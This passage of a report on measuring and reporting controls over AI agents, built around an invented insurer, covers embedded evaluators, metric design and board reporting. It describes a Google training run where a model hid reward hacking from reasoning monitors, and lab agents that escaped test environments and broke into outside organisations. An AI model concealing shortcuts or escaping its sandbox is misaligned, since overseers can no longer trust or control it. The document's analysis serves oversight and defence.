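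| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | On site, under rules agreed for each project |
| Scope | Broad assessments of risk | A defined question for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Each assessor publishes independently; Apollo Research can also explain the limits on its work |

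OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. With a narrow scope, readers know what the assessor looked at, but a company can steer assessors away from the area it is most worried about. The right to describe the limits publicly is therefore particularly valuable at OpenAI.

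Two METR publications of 5 November suggest how useful such rights are in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement is doing more than endorsing the company's view.

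The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of broad redaction rights. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

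### Independence and access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms don't prevent Anthropic from revoking METR's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners get their authority from the law, so a bank can't remove them.

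Apollo Research makes the opposite case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research now does embedded evaluation, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about monitors is hard to dispute, because testing a released model from outside could not have shown how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

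Gyges mostly addresses whether readers can believe an evaluator, and Apollo Research mostly addresses whether the evaluator can find anything. Without access, an outside auditor can do little more than ask questions, so even the most independent one is at the bottom of the evidence ranking. An insider who can be fired for an unwelcome conclusion may see everything but report only part of it. If a company can have only one of the two, access is probably more useful for finding faults, and independence for convincing others that the faults are gone.

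Repeatable tests reduce the conflict because a second team can rerun them without trusting the first. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The insurer can get much of both when it tests its payment limit. It gives an outside firm the agent's credentials, access to the change history and a contact at the bank, and lets the firm choose the test payments and dates. The security team may correct factual errors in the draft but not change the conclusions. If the team removes anything as confidential, the firm states what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusion depends on that evidence. The board and the security team receive the report at the same time, and only the board can end the firm's contract early.

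## Choosing a small set of measures

The insurer now has more than 20 figures about its controls, from ownership coverage to the time taken to revoke a token. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) Updating them all every quarter would take time away from repairs, and anyone who wanted to defend the controls could pick the five that look best. Schroeder and colleagues tell organisations starting to choose quantitative measures that "less is often more". They would leave out any figure that neither directly shows how a control performs nor tracks a material risk.

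A measure is worth keeping if it passes five tests:

1. *It bears on a decision.* Someone can say in advance what they would do differently if the figure were bad. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a public website that has to stay available. A daily count of how often outsiders scan its ports could be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone keep the site running.
2. *Its population is stated.* A reader can see what the percentage is a percentage of, and whether that includes items nobody has recorded.
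3. *It could come out badly.* Some plausible result would be evidence that a control is failing.
4. *It is repeatable.* Two people working separately from the same records would get the same figure.
5. *It is hard to improve without improving security.* A quick way to check is to ask how a team could get a better figure by Friday without protecting anything.

### Five common candidates

The table applies these tests to five measures in the form in which companies usually report them.

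| Measure | Decision it bears on | Population | Could it come out badly? | Repeatable? | Easiest way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with owners | Which agents to suspend | Often only registered agents | Yes | Yes | Type in a name |
| Blocked attacks | None that is clear | Unknown number of attacks | No | Only while the filter stays the same | Make the filter more sensitive |
| Policy violations | Which agents or rules to fix | Only actions in the log | Yes | If the rule is clear | Loosen the rule |
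| Incidents | What to repair | Only incidents somebody noticed | Yes | If staff agree on what counts | Stop looking |
| Staff trained | Whom to send on the course | Usually all staff | Rarely | Yes | Shorten the course |

All five fail the last test, but some are easier to fix than others. The share of agents with owners becomes a good measure if the insurer divides by all running agents and counts only owners who pass its four checks.

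The number of blocked attacks is the weakest of the five measures. Like a count of alerts, it can change for reasons unrelated to security, such as one person sending the same email 300 times. A manager can present a high number as proof that the filter works and a low one as proof that few people are attacking. The insurer should replace this count with the attack success rate from its tests, because a test team knows how many attacks it made.

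A count of policy violations helps find faults, but it depends on what the policy allows. The repaired gateway now refuses transfers to garages' own storage accounts. If the insurer checks those accounts and adds them to the approved list, violations will fall for a good reason. If the insurer approves the whole storage service again, violations will fall further, but customer files can leak as they did in May.

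The share of planted bad payment requests that managers reject is a much better guide to whether training worked than completion rates or quiz results. Schroeder and colleagues suggest reporting those two figures instead of rating participation "low, medium, or high". They are more precise than the ratings, but they still only measure how people did in the course. All the insurer's managers have completed their training, and they rejected only 33 of the 60 bad requests that the team planted.

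### Why incidents can rise when security improves

An incident enters the count only if somebody notices it:

incidents counted = incidents that happened × share noticed

Suppose 40 incidents happen in one quarter and staff notice 30% of them, so the report lists 12. The insurer then improves its monitoring, and the next quarter staff notice 80% of 30 incidents, so the report lists 24. Incidents fell by 25%, but the reported number doubled. A board that judged the security team by the reported number would punish it for the improvement and give it a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

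The insurer can partly correct for this by dividing the count by the detection rate from its seeded tests. That gives 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 for the first quarter and 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 for the second. The correction is rough because real incidents may be harder to notice than planted ones. With counts this small, chance alone could explain the fall from 40 to 30.

Schroeder and colleagues consider data from an incident database suspect if only a few parts of the organisation report to it. A department with no recorded incidents may never file reports.

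Reporting a share instead of a count doesn't necessarily help. As an example of an effectiveness measure, Schroeder and colleagues suggest charting the percentage of incidents caused by misconfigured access controls. If these misconfigurations caused 10 of 50 incidents last year and 10 of 100 this year, the percentage halves because other kinds of incident became more common, even though access controls are no better.

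Incidents are still worth recording because each one can show what to repair. They just make a poor score.

### Published targets and where they come from

Choosing a measure doesn't settle what value is good enough, and few sources offer numbers. An exception is Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, who set targets for hospitals that run AI agents. Their model has four levels of maturity, and a hospital must meet all seven targets at once to reach a level. Level 1 is "ad hoc", with fewer than half of agents having a named owner. The targets for the higher levels are:

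| Measure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 80% | 95% | 99% | Expert-derived |
| Median time to revoke credentials | 14 days | 7 days | 48 hours | Expert-derived |
| Tool calls logged | 60% | 85% | 95% | Regulatory expectation |
| Orphan agents, at most | 10% | 5% | 2% | Simulation parameter |
| Workflows limited to the minimum patient data | 60% | 80% | 95% | Regulatory expectation |
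| Agents outside their approved configuration, at most | 15% | 8% | 3% | Assumption |
| Incidents per agent per month, at most | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Expert-derived |

None of these numbers comes from observing hospitals. The paper describes only informal conversations with healthcare IT and security leaders, which the researchers used to check whether the framework was practical. The paper also acknowledges that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not prescribe controls specific to agents, so "regulatory expectation" may be a weaker basis than it sounds.

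Prakash and colleagues evaluated their framework with a simulation. They invented three hospitals that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents, and four ways of governing the agents, from no governance to the full framework. They ran each of the 12 combinations 1,000 times over six simulated months. Each month, random events such as an owner leaving or an attempted prompt injection occurred at rates the researchers chose. The full framework cut simulated incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

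That result mostly follows from the inputs. Prakash and colleagues assumed that the full framework can detect 78% to 92% of problems and that a generic risk framework detects 25% to 50%. Running the model 12,000 times shows precisely what those assumptions imply, but not whether they are true. When they assumed that adoption of the full framework stalled partway, simulated incidents in the medium hospital rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. The simulation compared ways of governing agents rather than ownership targets, so it gives no reason to prefer a 95% target to a 90% one. They say their results are projections and need testing in real hospitals.

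They also checked whether the share of orphan agents in the hospitals with no governance predicted the next month's incidents. The correlation was 0.60 in the medium hospital, about 0.42 in the small one and about −0.47 in the large one. (A correlation of 1 means two figures rise and fall exactly together, and −1 means one falls whenever the other rises.) The researchers suggest that incidents in the large hospital levelled off while orphan agents kept accumulating.

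A company therefore shouldn't use its orphan share to forecast incidents, since the relationship between them changes direction even within one model. The correlations don't show that orphan agents protect large hospitals or cause incidents in medium ones. Even the 0.60 for medium hospitals isn't proof of cause, because two figures that both climb over six months will correlate even if neither affects the other. A company should still find owners for its orphan agents because somebody may need to stop them.

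Meeting a target can also depend on details that a reader might not notice. In the insurer's inventory, 97% of agents have a named owner, which meets the Level 3 target. The share drops to 78% of the estimated 500 running agents, just short of the Level 2 target. The incident target allows more incidents when there are more agents. A hospital with 20 agents meets the Level 2 target with two incidents in a month and misses it with three, while the insurer could have 50 a month and still pass. The target also counts only noticed incidents, so a hospital could lose its level by improving its monitoring.

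The list of measures is more useful than the target numbers. Time to revoke credentials, for example, passes all five tests if someone tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail. The insurer would do better to base its targets on the harm it can accept. It could require a verified owner for every agent that can make payments, and suspend any of those agents without one, but accept verified owners for 90% of the agents that only summarise documents.

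### When people start working towards the number

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. At the insurer, naming one manager as the owner of every orphan agent would raise the percentage of agents with an owner but would be useless. Deleting those agents from the inventory would raise the same percentage and do harm, because nobody could find them in an emergency.

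El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of putting pressure on a measure depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. Pressure is more likely to backfire if very large gaps sometimes occur. A named-owner percentage allows a very large gap, since one spreadsheet edit can raise it to 100%. The percentage of owners who pass four checks leaves much less room for a gap, so the insurer can put more pressure on it.

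This can happen without anyone cheating. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant in which deliberate gaming is one of four ways a measure fails. In another, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. For instance, well-run teams may well keep tidy inventories, but tidying the inventory won't make a badly run team good at stopping its agents.

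A recent case at Google shows the strong form with unusually clear numbers. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google examined a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

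During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by related terms, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model did. Anyone who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

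This was one small training run, and it didn't lead to a production model. Because it concerned a model, it doesn't show how often security teams hide problems. But a company can easily create the same kind of pressure. If the insurer cut a manager's bonus for every incident the manager reported, it would penalise the report as well as the incident, and the easiest response would be to report less.

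### Pairing measures

Google could see the problem because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions themselves. A company can do the same by pairing each measure with one that would get worse, or at least fail to improve, if somebody took the easy route:

| Measure | Easy route to a better figure | Paired measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of registered agents with an owner | Delete entries without owners | Inventory coverage, using an estimate of all running agents |
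| Attack success rate | Refuse nearly everything | Wrongful block rate |
| False alarm rate | Make the monitor less sensitive | Detection rate in seeded tests |
| Incidents reported | Discourage reports | Detection rate in seeded tests |
| Average time to approve a request | Approve without reading | Share of planted bad requests that managers reject |

When the insurer repaired its gateway, the attack success rate in its tests fell from 2% to zero, but wrongful blocks rose from 3% to 5%. The first figure alone would have shown only the improvement. With both, managers can see that the repair also caused more interruptions, and can decide whether to reduce them by approving the garages' accounts.

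Pairing doesn't help if the same people can manipulate both measures. A team that plants only obvious violations will get a high detection rate without raising false alarms. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data. For seeded tests, it matters even more that someone outside the monitoring team chooses which violations to plant.

### Combining everything into one score

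Executives often ask for a single number, and the usual way to produce one is to average the controls' maturity ratings. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) rates agents on 12 dimensions, such as tool safety and human oversight, using five levels that start at 0 ("uncontrolled"). It keeps the dimensions separate and warns that a useful agent may still be unfit for production if it scores poorly on high-risk dimensions.

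An average can hide a gap in one dimension. An agent at level 4 on 11 dimensions and level 0 on tool safety averages 3.7. An agent at level 3 on all 12 averages 3.0, so it looks worse, even though nobody controls what the first agent does with its tools.

A deeper problem with the arithmetic is that the levels are labels. Schroeder and colleagues explain that in an assessment of "level 3", the 3 stands for a set of qualities and does not keep its value outside that assessment. Only the order of the levels is meaningful, so the gaps between them can differ in size. Prakash and colleagues' targets for ownership require another 15 percentage points to move from Level 2 to Level 3 and another four to move from Level 3 to Level 4, but an average treats the two steps as equal.

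Averaging levels across controls can rank agents differently depending on how the levels are numbered, which is arbitrary. Suppose one agent is at levels 4 and 1 on two controls, and another is at level 3 on both. Their averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second agent ranks higher. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 4, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first agent would rank higher, with an average of 5.5 against 3.

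Taking the lowest level avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels. Prakash and colleagues' rule that a hospital must meet all seven targets works this way. But under this method, a company can fix six weaknesses and see no change in its score. Even with the full framework, only 18% to 21% of the simulated hospitals reached Level 2 within six months.

Simple scores still have advantages. Busy people will read them, and a formula fixed in advance stops managers from choosing whichever figure looks best each quarter. Ratings are also easier to produce than measurements when a company has little data. The insurer could sensibly use a rough score to decide which of its 430 known agents to inspect first, because a mistake would only change the order of inspection. It shouldn't use the score as evidence that those agents are safe.

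Some combined figures have a clear meaning. The insurer multiplied three percentages to estimate that its gateway stopped about 65% of forbidden transfers in April. Multiplying worked because each percentage was a proportion of the transfers counted in the one before.

### A recommended set

Seven measures cover the controls on the insurer's agents without much overlap:

| Measure | Formula | Population | Claim it supports |
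|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership coverage | Running agents whose owner passes the four checks ÷ all running agents | Every running agent, including an estimate of unrecorded ones | Someone answers for the agents and can have them stopped |
| Enforcement coverage | Actions that a limit checked and could have refused ÷ all actions it should have checked | All such actions in the quarter, counted from a source other than the limit's own log | The limit is in place and operating |
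| Attack success rate | Test attacks that achieve their aim ÷ attacks attempted | Attacks on the current version, including new ones, reported separately for each kind of harm | The controls are effective against these kinds of attack |
| Wrongful block rate | Legitimate actions refused ÷ legitimate actions attempted | A sample of ordinary work, including requests that managers review | Staff can work without needing to bypass the controls |
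| Timely detection rate | Planted violations that staff recognise within the target time ÷ violations planted | Violations spread across kinds of agent and times of day | Monitoring leads to a response in time |
| Bad-request rejection rate | Planted bad requests that managers reject ÷ bad requests planted | Requests spread across everyone who approves agents' actions | Human approval stops bad requests |
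| Timely stop rate | Agents with all work ended and all credentials dead within the target time ÷ agents tested | A random draw from all agents the company can name | Staff can contain an agent in an emergency |

Enforcement coverage is the only one of the seven measures that the insurer has not yet calculated. In April, 49,500 of 52,000 outbound connections reached the gateway, which enforced the rule on 27 of the 30 days. If traffic was spread evenly over the month, the gateway could have refused about 44,550 connections, or 86%. The insurer has to print beside that figure that it excludes the 40 agents on the supplier's platform.

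The wrongful block rate is a check on both the attack success rate and the bad-request rejection rate, because it would rise sharply if a gateway or a manager refused everything. Incidents, policy violations and training records stay with the security team, which needs them for investigations.

A company that can't track all seven measures should probably start with ownership coverage, enforcement coverage and the timely stop rate. Measuring these three requires no new attacks. Ownership coverage and the timely stop rate also help against harms that nobody thought to test for, because the company can still call the agent's owner and cut off its access.

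## What leadership should receive

The seven measures help the insurer's staff run and repair its controls. Executives and board members have a different job. They decide whether an agent may do more, should do less or should stop, and whether to accept a risk or pay to reduce it. A report to them should start from those decisions and include the evidence that could change them. (All the insurer's figures and dates in this section are invented.)

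Security staff and boards often haven't agreed on how much risk is too much. In Okta's survey, 31% of the 306 security executives felt fully aligned with their company's top executives and board on acceptable AI risk. The US figure was 12%, but that is only about five of roughly 43 respondents. The survey didn't ask board members, and security executives who agreed with the board on nearly everything might still not have said "fully".

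The security chief and each director can separately write down how much money an agent could lose in a day before they would want it halted. If the answers range from $10,000 to $5 million, they should agree on a limit before they discuss whether the controls are good enough.

### Evidence that would change a decision

The insurer's board is deciding whether the 25 agents that settle small claims, which can now pay up to 5,000 dollars, should settle claims of up to 20,000. It may also have to restrict or halt agents, accept a risk or fund a repair:

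| Decision | Evidence in favour | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | The limits hold at the new level, and staff can stop these particular agents | Someone finds a way around a limit, or an agent turns out to have no real owner |
| Restrict | A control fails in some situations and holds in others | A repair passes a retest that includes new attacks |
| Halt | Harm is continuing, or nobody can tell what the agent did | Staff find the cause, fix it and account for every affected action |
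| Accept a risk | The company could bear the worst likely loss, and a repair would cost more | The loss estimate rises, the agent changes, or the acceptance expires |
| Pay for a repair | The control fails a test, and the repair would prevent more loss than it costs | A restriction gives the same protection for less |

Expanding what an agent can do should take more evidence than restricting it. If the board wrongly raises the limit, the insurer may send out payments it can't get back, whereas wrongly keeping the old limit makes some customers wait longer for their money.

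OpenAI advises companies to set a gate for such expansions. Before they increase an agent's reach, they document how it could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The insurer's board also needs to know how much a misbehaving claims agent could pay out before staff stop it:

possible loss = payments per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop) × largest payment

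An agent that settles 40 claims an hour could make 20 payments if staff took 15 minutes to notice a problem and another 15 to stop it. Those payments would total 100,000 dollars at the current limit and 400,000 at the new one. But in the insurer's tests, staff either missed 14 of 50 planted violations or took longer than 15 minutes to recognise them. If nobody noticed for an eight-hour day, the agent could make 320 payments, or 6.4 million dollars at the new limit. The 25 agents also share a model, so one bad update could affect them all.

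A daily limit on each agent's payments, enforced by the payment system, would cap the loss whether or not anyone noticed the problem. If the limit were $100,000, a misbehaving agent could lose at most that much in a day. For this decision, a test of the limit would therefore be more useful to the board than a better ownership figure for the whole company.

The board could also approve less than staff ask for. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to a standing expansion of authority. A three-month trial with five agents would produce evidence from real claims, and the higher limit would lapse unless someone justified renewing it.

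Halting an agent is easier if the company has already decided the conditions for restarting it. OpenAI recommends writing these conditions down for each production deployment. Without them, the claims department will press for a restart as unpaid claims accumulate, and the company may accept whatever fixes staff can finish quickly.

If the board accepts a risk, the record needs an amount, the name of the person accepting the risk and an expiry date. Without these, nobody can tell an accepted risk from a neglected one.

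One problem with requests to pay for repairs is that the people asking for the money also write the report. In Okta's survey, 39% of respondents cited budget and staffing limits as a barrier to securing AI. Okta advises security chiefs to present controls as a way for the business to move faster, which can be true. The insurer, for example, can't safely raise its claims limit without a daily total. But a security chief who reports mainly to win an argument will be tempted to leave out weak results, so each request should also state what a restriction would achieve without the repair.

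### What to report monthly, quarterly and at once

Each month, executives need a list of problems they can fix before the next report. At the insurer, these include payment agents whose owners have left and exceptions past their repair date. Executives also need a list of changes to models, prompts and tools since the last tests, because such changes can invalidate earlier results. The monthly report should include the attack success rate only if someone has rerun the attacks. Repeating July's figure in August and September would make one result look like three months of evidence.

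Each quarter, the board needs to know whether results are within the limits it set, which risk acceptances are about to expire, what nobody has tested, and what staff want it to decide. More frequent figures could mislead it. If the insurer can really stop 85% of its agents in time, a drill with 20 agents will usually give 14 to 20 passes. A director who saw 19 one month and 15 the next might demand an explanation for a change due to chance.

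Some events can't wait for either report. OpenAI bases the severity of an incident on what changed, what remains active and whether other deployments may be exposed. The insurer turns this into four triggers for telling its executives and the board's chair on the same day:

- Customer data may have reached someone the insurer doesn't control.
- Agents have made unauthorised payments of more than 50,000 dollars in total.
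- Staff have ordered an agent to stop, and it is still working 15 minutes later.
- A control that the board relied on for a decision was off, or somebody has found a way around it.

The reporting deadline runs from when someone has good reason to suspect one of these events, because an investigation can take weeks. In April the gateway recorded forbidden transfers for three days without blocking them. Whoever discovered this should have reported it under the fourth trigger the day they found it, and then searched the three days of records for customer files.

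Few companies have practised any of this. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a September survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT. 64% said their organisation had never run an exercise for an AI incident, 8% said it ran them regularly, and another 17% said it included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises. A drill should include the call to the board's chair, because a message from an engineer to a director can be delayed as easily as a stop command in a supplier's queue.

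### Legal duties of executives and boards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, as in force in June 2026, they must also name any committee responsible for that oversight and explain how the board or committee learns about the risks. If the insurer is listed in the United States, it may have to describe its quarterly report on agents as part of that explanation.

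Item 106 doesn't mention AI, and it requires companies to describe their oversight but doesn't set a standard for it. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so the agents on the supplier's platform count. The definition also covers a series of related events, so several small leaks through the same gap could count as one incident.

But the legal definition covers only events that jeopardise the company's own systems or the information in them. An agent that renewed a subscription without authority probably wouldn't qualify, and an agent that used the insurer's network to attack another company might not either. Executives would want to hear about both, so the definition is too narrow for deciding what the insurer should report to them.

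The deadline for disclosing an incident comes from a different rule. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that a company has four business days from when it determines that an incident is material, rather than from when it discovers the incident, with a narrow exception for national security and public safety. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay", so a security team can't withhold bad news to postpone the deadline.

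These duties may get lighter. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the SEC's chair, Atkins (2026), invited comments until 13 April on revising the rules that include Item 106, to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* lists the idea of simplifying Item 106 so that it doesn't end up "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Critics of the rule are right that a disclosure duty shouldn't work as a hidden rule on how to run a company, but a board that would be embarrassed to describe its oversight probably ought to change it. In November the SEC proposed changes to its rules on executive pay, but its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would not amend Item 106.

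A separate US rule that would require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents has not taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still waiting for White House review.

EU law places duties directly on the people who run a company. The NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires a company's management body to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Its members can be liable for breaches of these duties. NIS2 does not cover insurance, so an insurer in the EU comes under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. DORA gives the management body ultimate responsibility for managing IT risk. It also requires a first notice of a major incident within four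 hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, which is much earlier than the SEC's deadline.

Neither EU law was written with AI agents in mind, but an agent that pays claims is part of an insurer's IT. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, addressed AI directly in an August 2025 opinion. It expects an insurer's board to take responsibility for the company's overall use of AI and to know enough about that use and its risks.

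The UK's voluntary Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in April 2025, asks boards to require formal reports at least quarterly, choose measures to track and agree a tolerance for each. Companies are most likely to skip the tolerance, but it is the most useful part, because a board that has agreed in advance how many failed stops it will accept has less left to decide when the reports arrive.

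### The European Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission recently asked two AI developers for much the same evidence that a board should want. Its AI Office gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

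In October the EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents left test environments and broke into outside organisations. The office had already reviewed documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

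A security chief who briefs a board on a supplier should distinguish a request for information from a formal investigation, since directors may react quite differently to the two. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. By 6 December, however, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, and a spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that a formal investigation could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

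Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were in tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the Commission wanted to know whether any affected organisations were in the EU. The companies' argument for exemption seems stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory than for one that reached somebody else's database. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

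The insurer doesn't develop models, so these rules don't apply to it, and a formal investigation of its model supplier wouldn't show that the insurer's own gateway fails. Its directors should still ask Virkkunen's questions about their own agents: what keeps an agent inside its limits, who outside the team has tested those limits, and what staff monitor while the agent runs. Like the AI Office, they may need to ask for more than they first receive.

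### Disputes about the form of the report

People who advise boards disagree about how long such a report should be. A board may have 20 minutes a quarter for AI agents, which is enough to discuss six lines properly but not sixty. The Australian Institute of Company Directors lists cyber reports that are hard to digest and full of jargon among its warning signs for boards. A long report also protects its writers, who can later say they disclosed a problem even if it was buried deep in the text.

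The argument for fuller evidence is that whoever shortens a report chooses what to leave out. DORA holds directors responsible for IT risks even if a summary omitted them, and directors can't challenge results they never saw. A sensible compromise is a one-page report with the full records available. Each quarter, the directors choose the line that matters most to the pending decision and draw another at random, and staff back up both with the records. A random draw alone would be too weak, because with six lines and one draw a quarter, any given line has about a 48% chance of going unchecked for a whole year.

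Red, amber and green ratings have advantages over estimated losses. Directors can read them at a glance, staff can rate a control even with little data, and choosing a colour forces managers to commit to a judgement. But the colour depends on a threshold, and results are often too uncertain to place on one side of it. If green means that staff can stop at least 80% of agents in time, the insurer's drill result of 85% is green, but the true rate could be as low as 62%.

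Estimated losses can be compared directly with the cost of a repair. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US body, favours them. Its handbook on cyber risk wants directors and managers to discuss financial exposure and decide which risks to accept, reduce or transfer, for example through insurance. The objection is that the estimates often rest on a number nobody has measured. Suppose the insurer's managers receive between 2 and 40 bad payment requests a year, averaging 20,000 dollars each, and approve 45% of them, as they did in the test:

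yearly loss = bad requests a year × share approved × average payment

The result is anywhere from 18,000 to 360,000 dollars. An executive who reported the midpoint, 189,000, would be presenting a guess as a finding.

The insurer can still use the calculation to find how many bad requests a year would justify a control. A second check on large payments would cost 50,000 dollars a year. If it halved the share of bad requests that managers approve, it would save 4,500 dollars per bad request, so it would pay for itself at about 11 a year. Directors would only need to judge whether the insurer gets more than that, which the fraud team may well know, rather than forecast the number precisely. Colours are fine for showing whether a result is within the board's tolerance, as long as there is a fourth one for "we can't tell".

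Leadership reports also have to divide limited space between percentages and named exceptions. A percentage shows how large a problem is and whether it is shrinking. Names can tempt directors into managing individual agents, which is the executives' job, and one memorable failure may distract them from many less memorable ones. But a percentage counts all agents equally. The insurer's ownership figure is 97% whether one of its 12 agents without a named owner pays claims and the other 11 summarise documents, or all 12 pay claims.

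The names matter more when the board has to decide about particular agents. The insurer probably has about 190 orphan agents, too many to list, but it can name every one that makes payments, sends data outside the company or changes customer records, and report the rest as a percentage.

### A one-page report for the insurer

In October the insurer's board receives a single page. The first line is a recommendation to keep the claims agents' limit at 5,000 dollars until January, then consider a three-month trial of a 20,000-dollar limit with five agents.

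| Claim | Population | Result, with 95% range | Test date and tester | Exceptions | Decision sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real owner answers for each agent | All running agents, estimated at 500 | About 62% verified (52% to just over 70%); 97% of the 400 registered agents have a recorded owner | August, internal audit | 3 of the 25 claims agents have no real owner | Suspend those 3 on 1 November unless someone accepts ownership |
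| The payment system refuses payments above an agent's limit | Single payments above the limit | 60 of 60 refused (failure rate could be up to 4.9%) | September, internal audit | The limit ignores sales tax; two payments of 3,000 dollars for one invoice both went through | Pay 60,000 dollars to include tax and enforce totals per invoice and per day |
| Customer files can't reach outsiders' accounts | New prompt-injection attacks on the repaired gateway | 0 of 100 succeeded (true rate could be up to 3%) | July, security testers | 25 of 500 ordinary actions blocked; agents' model replaced in September | Accept the remaining risk until a retest in December |
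| Managers reject bad payment requests | Requests planted among managers who approve payments | 33 of 60, or 55% (42% to 68%) | July to September, security testers | Managers approved 27, which the payment system voided | Pay 50,000 dollars a year for a second check |
| Staff recognise a violation within 15 minutes | Violations planted over a month | 36 of 50, or 72% (58% to 84%) | August, internal audit | Staff recognised 4 late and missed 10 | Allow no higher claims limit without a daily total |
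| Staff can stop an agent and cancel its access within 15 minutes | The 430 agents the insurer can name | 17 of 20, or 85% (62% to 97%) | September, internal audit | The claims letters, fraud checks and garage bookings agents failed | Drill all 25 claims agents before January |

A note at the bottom lists what nobody measured. The insurer estimates that it is running about 70 agents it has not found, and it doesn't know how often criminals attack the ones it has found.

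The payment line shows why exceptions need their own column. All 60 tests passed, but split payments still get around the limit. Fixing this costs $60,000 and also adds the daily total that the board needs before it can raise the limit.

The stop drill gives the board little help with this decision because a random draw of 20 agents from 430 would include only about one of the 25 claims agents. The 85% result is therefore almost no evidence of whether staff can stop those agents, so the page includes a request for a separate drill.

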